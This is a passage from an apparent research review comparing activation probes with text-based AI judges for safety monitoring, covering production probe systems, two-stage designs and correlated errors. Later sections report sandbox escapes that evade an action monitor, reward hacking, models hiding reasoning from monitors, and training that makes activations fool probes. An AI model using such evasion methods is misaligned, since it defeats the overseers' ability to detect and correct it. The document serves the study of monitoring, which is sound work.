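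Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in such a simple network, and that rotating them would make the combined direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this objection is less plausible in real models, where the two parts can belong to different components. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

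The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where John gives Mary something and the model has to supply her name. Makelov and colleagues searched one block of the network for a direction along which patching would make the model prefer "John". Patching along it reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7%, but patching the entire block slightly strengthened that preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that later computation ignores, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Comparing the patch with one of the whole vector, and then dropping the ignored part, can therefore expose some false successes.

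Interventions also tend to put a model into states it wouldn't reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues found this with three common methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in four models and searched for a working intervention while excluding the true one. On one task, the search still appeared to succeed for 8–26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

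### Removal tests on real models

Published results differ on whether removing a harm direction changes a model's behaviour. This complicates using removal as the deciding check, even though steering is an easy test to pass. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), steering along the main harm direction cut the success rate of one type of attack from 94% to 50%, but removing that direction left the share of safe replies to harmful requests almost unchanged, at 91% compared with 89%. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a harm direction substantially reduced refusals of attack prompts that the models would normally refuse.

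If behaviour stays the same after the removal, the model may still be reading a second copy of the information, as it might in the example $h=(y,y)$. A collapse in behaviour doesn't show that the information is gone either, because the model may have lost only the copy it reads. Jiang tested this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A new probe fitted after the removal almost always recovered the original accuracy.

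Jiang then kept fitting and removing directions until no linear probe could read the answer or a limit was reached. On two of the three main tasks, removing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced their accuracy above chance by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. The models had been using information that seemed unimportant when only one direction was removed. In one run, however, the model still solved the task after linear probes could no longer read the answer, so it didn't need the readable copy at that layer.

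A direction made from class averages captures all such copies together, but it may also include something irrelevant. Suppose harmful training examples differ from harmless ones by 1 in a value the model uses and by 3 in tone, which it ignores. The direction is then proportional to $(1,3)$. On new requests with a constant tone, removing this direction leaves 90% of the variation in the value the model uses, so the model's behaviour may hardly change. This would mean the probe is poor, but it wouldn't show that the model ignores harm.

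The direction a probe reads can also affect only some of the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a direction in Gemma-2-9B that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. Removing that direction changed 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers.

They also split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed 6.8% of answers, compared with 0.7% for 16 random features. Removing 16 that ranked high on both alignment and estimated effect on the output changed 12.1%. A feature can therefore align closely with the probe but have little effect on the answer. In a separate count, 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal pushed the model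 towards "False" without making it more honest.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a sharper separation in Gemma-2-2B between the features that contribute to a toxicity probe's score and those that contribute to the model's next word. Removing features that contributed only to the score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word always changed that word but left the score at 101.8. However, the model was continuing a text, such as a neutral report that quotes an insult, so its next word need not depend on toxicity. A judge that has to assess the insult might well use the features that affected only the probe's score here.

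### A model's own answer about harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to a judge's verdict in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the last token of the full prompt. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each one represented.

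They therefore followed the request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A push towards refusal should favour "No", while a judgment that the request is harmful should favour "Certainly". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference is hard to explain as general disruption. It is good evidence that the harmfulness direction can influence a model's verdict on harm, although steering can't establish that ordinary verdicts depend on it.

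The result also suggests another explanation for the 73° angle. Llorente-Saguer constructs the last-token direction in the same way as a well-known refusal direction, so the two harm directions may partly reflect different things, one recognising harm and the other preparing to refuse. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether they are two views of one feature or two separate features.

### When presence is enough

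A signal that predicts the label on new data is useful for flagging harm whether or not the model uses it, so the relevant comparison is with other detectors. Llorente-Saguer's optimised directions had an AUROC of at least 0.941 in every model on collections of harmful requests not used for fitting. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, these directions caught 80% of harmful ones on average, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and WildGuard nearly all. But Zhao and colleagues' detector, which is based on the model's own activations, was 75% accurate on requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, while Llama Guard 3 was only 17.8% accurate.

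The objection is serious when someone claims that the judge "knew" the answer, because a probe can be just as accurate even if it reads a copy of the information that the model does not use.

Whether a probe reads what the model itself uses also matters when someone expects its signal to last. In Gemma-3, the directions fitted before and after instruction tuning were 73° apart. On the tuned model, the old direction caught only 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted one. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.979 to 0.922, so an operator who checked only that figure could miss the failure. But the old direction lost at most seven percentage points in the other three model families, and Zhao and colleagues report that their harmfulness signal survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests.

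Evidence that a model uses a direction gives some reason to expect the direction to last, because later layers depend on the information there. But further training can change those layers too, and a changed task can disrupt a probe without any training, as Jang and colleagues' negated questions did. Gemma-3 still represented harm, and 200 labelled requests were enough to find the representation again. An operator therefore needs fresh labelled examples after each change to the model or its task, even if the probe passed every earlier causal test.

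## Probes in working oversight systems

Google runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic uses one in the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both read the activations of the model answering the user, not those of a separate judge. That model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

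Some of the studies behind these systems also compared the probe with the probed model's own verdict, which gives direct evidence on whether judges have hidden knowledge.

### Finding a harmful request in a very long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt, but not while it writes the answer. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

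The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training chips, and including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding a request with code from software repositories. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, which fails when the harmful part is short. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +9 each and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is

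$$\frac{100\cdot 9 - 899{,}900}{900{,}000} \approx -0.999,$$

so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score instead gives 9, but it also makes long prompts prone to false alarms. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues' preferred design is a compromise. A small neural network first transforms each activation vector. The probe then gives each token a harm score $v_j$ and a positive weight $a_j$, averages the scores within every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average:

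$$\max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

A single stray token now has less influence, and the surrounding code no longer obscures a harmful passage. The full probe combines ten such weightings.

Results in the table are percentages. The weighted error in the last column combines nine error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have by far the largest weight because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

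| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe (weighted average of all tokens) | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 21.93 |
| Ten-token windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
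| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 2.21 |

Long inputs can also defeat a judge that reads text, as Flash-Lite's 55% shows. Windows solved most of the probe's problem with length, but not its other problems. When another model rewrote attacks as natural-sounding stories, the window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The probe did better than Flash on publicly known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% of them while Flash missed 8.7%.

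Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes that Google then deployed against cyber misuse. The researchers warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### The probed model as a judge

The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers also gave the same model a detection prompt and used it as a judge. Its verdicts had a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.50% for the best probe trained on short prompts, a variant of the window design. The paper says this variant outperforms all the language models, but Flash and Pro both had lower errors in its results.

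The ranking depends partly on the weight given to missed attacks. The paper's formula gives them a weight of 5, but the printed scores fit a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the probe would beat Pro (about 3.6% against 4.1%) but still lose to Flash (3.1%). The error bars are wide enough to allow a tie.

So Flash's activations show no sign of a better assessment than the one it writes, even though the probe was trained on labelled data and the researchers picked the best of 100 training runs. However, the probe read those activations while Flash was processing an ordinary request and had not been asked to assess anything.

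McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do real harm. This differs from a safety verdict, since a question about a medicine dose can be high-stakes but innocent. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples for training and tested the probes on quite different data, including medical transcripts and records of tool use. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while Llama-3.3-70B caught about 55% when asked directly.

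With 32 labeled examples from the target data, the probes' AUROC rose to 0.94, and with 256 it passed 0.97, overtaking the prompted Llama. TACIT's lead over the agent guards depended on such labels in much the same way. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the prompted Llama the same examples, so the probes' final lead may come from the labels.

Isolated words can also mislead these probes. McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave a high-stakes rating to a remark about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe the same fault in biological and chemical weapons probes that react to technical terms in innocent questions. They make the probe average the scores of its eight highest-scoring windows, so that one alarming term can't decide the result. This caught more harmful exchanges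 at the same rate of false alarms.

### A probe that chooses what the judge reads

Probes need little compute but raise too many false alarms to act on alone, so developers use them to decide which exchanges a more compute-intensive judge should read.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on a large Claude 3 model to detect prompts asking about biological weapons. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% to 9% as much to run as the monitored model. Retraining only the model's last layer to write "harmful" or "not" did better, matching a classifier that costs 25% as much. So with labeled training data, the model's own output could express more than a linear probe recovered. Using a probe or the retrained layer to choose which prompts to send to a fully fine-tuned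 copy of the large model cut costs more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy.

The system from 2026 watches the whole exchange while the model writes. A linear probe on all layers of the monitored model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeps a running average of its token scores. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

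$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the classifier read. People paid to attack the system spent an estimated 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

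A hypothetical example shows why two stages help so much. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. A probe catches 95 of them and flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. A judge then reads the 10,094 flagged exchanges. If it detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it finds $95\times 0.9\approx 86$ harmful exchanges and raises $9{,}999\times 0.005\approx 50$ false alarms.

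| System | Harmful exchanges found | False alarms | Exchanges the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 90 | about 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probe, then judge | about 86 | about 50 | 10,094 |

With the probe added, the system misses about four harmful exchanges that the judge alone would find. But the judge reads a hundredth as much, and 63% of the alarms are real, up from under 2%.

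Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that assessing one coding-agent trajectory with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $0.42. At that price, a million assessments would cost about $420,000.

The example assumes a good probe. If the probe caught only 43% at the same false-alarm rate, as McKenzie and colleagues' probe did on unfamiliar data, at most 43 harmful exchanges would reach the judge, which would catch about 39 of them.

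### When both stages make the same mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the two stages make errors independently. It uses the judge's average false-alarm rate for the harmless exchanges that the probe passed on, but the judge may be more likely to flag those than other harmless exchanges. In the worst case, all 5,000 harmless exchanges that the judge would flag are among the 9,999 that the probe passed on, and the system raises 5,000 false alarms instead of 50.

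Shared misses matter less in this design than in one where either stage can raise the alarm by itself. Here the system finds 85 of the 100 harmful exchanges if the probe and the judge have no misses in common, and 90 if the judge would have missed the same five as the probe. If either stage could raise the alarm, the two together would miss on average $100\times 0.05\times 0.1 = 0.5$ harmful exchanges with independent errors, but 5 if the judge missed everything the probe missed.

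Two detectors can make errors on the same exchanges because those exchanges are hard. In the Gemini tests, the window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, while Flash flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. If a million harmless prompts included 20,000 security questions and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, both detectors would flag about 210 of the same prompts, even if their errors were independent within each group. Multiplying their average rates would give an estimate of only 47.

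A shared representation can make this worse, because a request that the model misreads may mislead both stages. The clearest evidence comes from Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They asked a version of GPT-4o questions such as whether a passage contained harassment, and recorded from the same run both its logits for "Yes" and "No" and its activations just before the answer. A classifier that combined the logits with a probe on those activations barely outperformed the better of the two alone.

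Anthropic's 2026 results are more encouraging. On attempted jailbreaks, scores from a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate Haiku classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also resisted more attacks than either alone. But the researchers measured this agreement on attacks, so it is weak evidence of whether the two would raise the same false alarms on ordinary traffic. In the 2025 study, a filter built on the large model sometimes slightly improved on that model's fine-tuned copy, so systems built from the same model can evidently make different errors.

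Text judges from the same developer can also make similar errors. Apollo Research compared 16 models on 2,904 coding trajectories and found that errors correlated at up to 0.78 between some Claude models and at 0.76 between two GPT models. The best combinations of judges always included models from different developers.

An attacker can make these averages irrelevant by finding a prompt that the probe reliably scores as harmless. Such a prompt never reaches the judge, however good the judge is. Cunningham and colleagues raised this concern in 2025, when nobody had yet attacked their probes directly.

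### Prompt, logits, probe or fine-tuning

Someone who wants better assessments from a judge can start by changing the prompt, which requires no labels. A stricter prompt was enough to make GPT-4o-mini resist refusal-like framing. The next step is to try using the logits, if the provider exposes them.

The choice between a probe and the judge's own output depends partly on how many labelled examples are available to train the probe. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, GPT-4o's logits were a strong baseline, but probes overtook them given enough training examples. The probes' advantage was largest for detecting GPT-4o's own wrong answers to factual questions. The most efficient probe read the activations after a prompt asked about the category of interest, so it was a probe on a judge. Putting up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't improve the verdict, and for harassment and violence more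 examples tended to make it worse.

Tillman and Mossing think they may have underestimated how well the verdicts could perform, because they spent little effort on the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also didn't fine-tune GPT-4o. They note that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on moderation.

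Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) did include a fine-tuned judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* Their probes read the internals of Qwen2.5-32B, which had written the answers. They fine-tuned a separate text judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on data from the same source, and also tested Qwen3Guard as released. The last two columns use a threshold that should have flagged 5% of safe answers.

| Monitor | AUROC | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
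|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of tokens | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Probe, rolling windows | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

A fine-tuned judge less than a quarter the size of the probed model was more accurate than any of the probes. On new data, the averaging probe flagged almost four times as many safe answers as intended, even though the difference in AUROC looks trivial. In a two-stage system, the judge would then have almost four times as much to read.

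The probes' advantage was efficiency, as Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The rolling probe also worked well on answers still in progress, catching 91.3% of unsafe answers and interrupting 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and interrupted 5.8%.

A larger probe can be more accurate. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached a 35-million-parameter probe to the model serving the user, a three-billion-parameter Llama. On a benchmark it had not been trained on, the probe had an F1 of 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for WildGuard and 53.3% for simple pooling. A probe that large does a good deal of computation itself, so its score is weaker evidence of what the Llama had already computed.

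### Labels, access and reasons

The source of a probe's labels determines what the probe can show. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts for the Gemini probes, while McKenzie and colleagues took their labels from GPT-4o. In the tests behind its 2026 system, Anthropic trained a probe on the scores of a classifier made from Claude Sonnet 4. A probe trained on a model's outputs can't be evidence that the same model contains information those outputs leave out. Apollo Research's reference scores also come from language models, though those models were told which failure the researchers had inserted into each trajectory.

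Access is a harder limit for most users. The 16 judges in Apollo Research's comparison are commercial models, and their developers don't give customers the activations. A customer can run an open model as a judge and fit a probe to it, but that model then has to process every exchange, which removes most of the saving. Guan and colleagues did this in one experiment, passing smaller models' answers through Qwen2.5-32B. For a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training, blocking the answers the probe flagged cut successful attacks from 50% to 4% and raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 12.4%.

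When a policy changes, the operator of a prompted judge can rewrite the prompt the same day, while a probe may need new labels and a new threshold. Tillman and Mossing name the category in the prompt and then probe, which may reduce the number of labels required but needs extra processing for every category.

A probe also produces a score without an explanation. In one of Apollo Research's examples, an agent had instructions to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and changed real data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the severity 2 out of 10, against a reference score of 8. In its explanation, it correctly identified the violation but dismissed the effect as trivial. A reviewer can see from this text that the judge noticed the violation but underrated it. A probe score of 0.2 wouldn't show whether the violation had been missed or underrated. Written reasons may not be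 the real cause of a score, but a reviewer can check them.

### Agents that are becoming harder to monitor

Much of today's oversight depends on text judges. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main way of overseeing the agents that developers use internally. Those monitors read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

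In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are declining, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

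In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, and the model was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

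OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to stronger reasoning without written steps, and links reinforcement learning to more control over what a model writes.

This makes the choice of which model to probe more important. A probe on a judge can't recover a plan that neither the text nor the actions reveal, but a probe on the agent might. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and probes that detect it in real time.

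### Training a model against a probe

A developer with such a probe may be tempted to use it in training, so that the model learns to avoid whatever the probe detects. In simplified form, training would then minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,(w\cdot h),$$

where $w\cdot h$ is the probe's score and $\beta$ sets how heavily a high score counts. The model can lower this score by giving up the bad behaviour. It can also keep the behaviour and represent it differently. As in Jiang's example, it might store the relevant fact twice, as $h=(y,y)$, while the probe reads only the first copy. Training can change this to $(0,y)$, which brings the score to zero without affecting anything that depends on the second copy. The falling score looks the same in both cases.

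*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* showed that optimisation can make a model's activations look harmless to a monitor while the harmful behaviour continues. Using probe scores to choose between versions of a model or to filter training data should also push models towards this kind of evasion, but less strongly.

Probes face a much easier test when a model's training doesn't penalise their scores, because the model isn't rewarded for changing the activations they read. In one such case, He and colleagues applied probes from the original models to versions fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers, and the probes still reached an AUROC of about 0.99.

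Tillman and Mossing discuss a related risk that training might lead a judge to excuse unsafe outputs from the model it oversees if the two share weights. The monitoring prompt itself could trigger this behavior. A probe that reads the monitored model's normal run avoids that trigger because it adds no prompt. They didn't train models under this kind of pressure, so how well either method would hold up is unknown.

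A developer can fit a second probe to different labels, keep it out of the model's training, and use it as a check. But if both probes depend on the same part of the representation, training may hide the signal from both, so the developer also needs to test the model's behavior.
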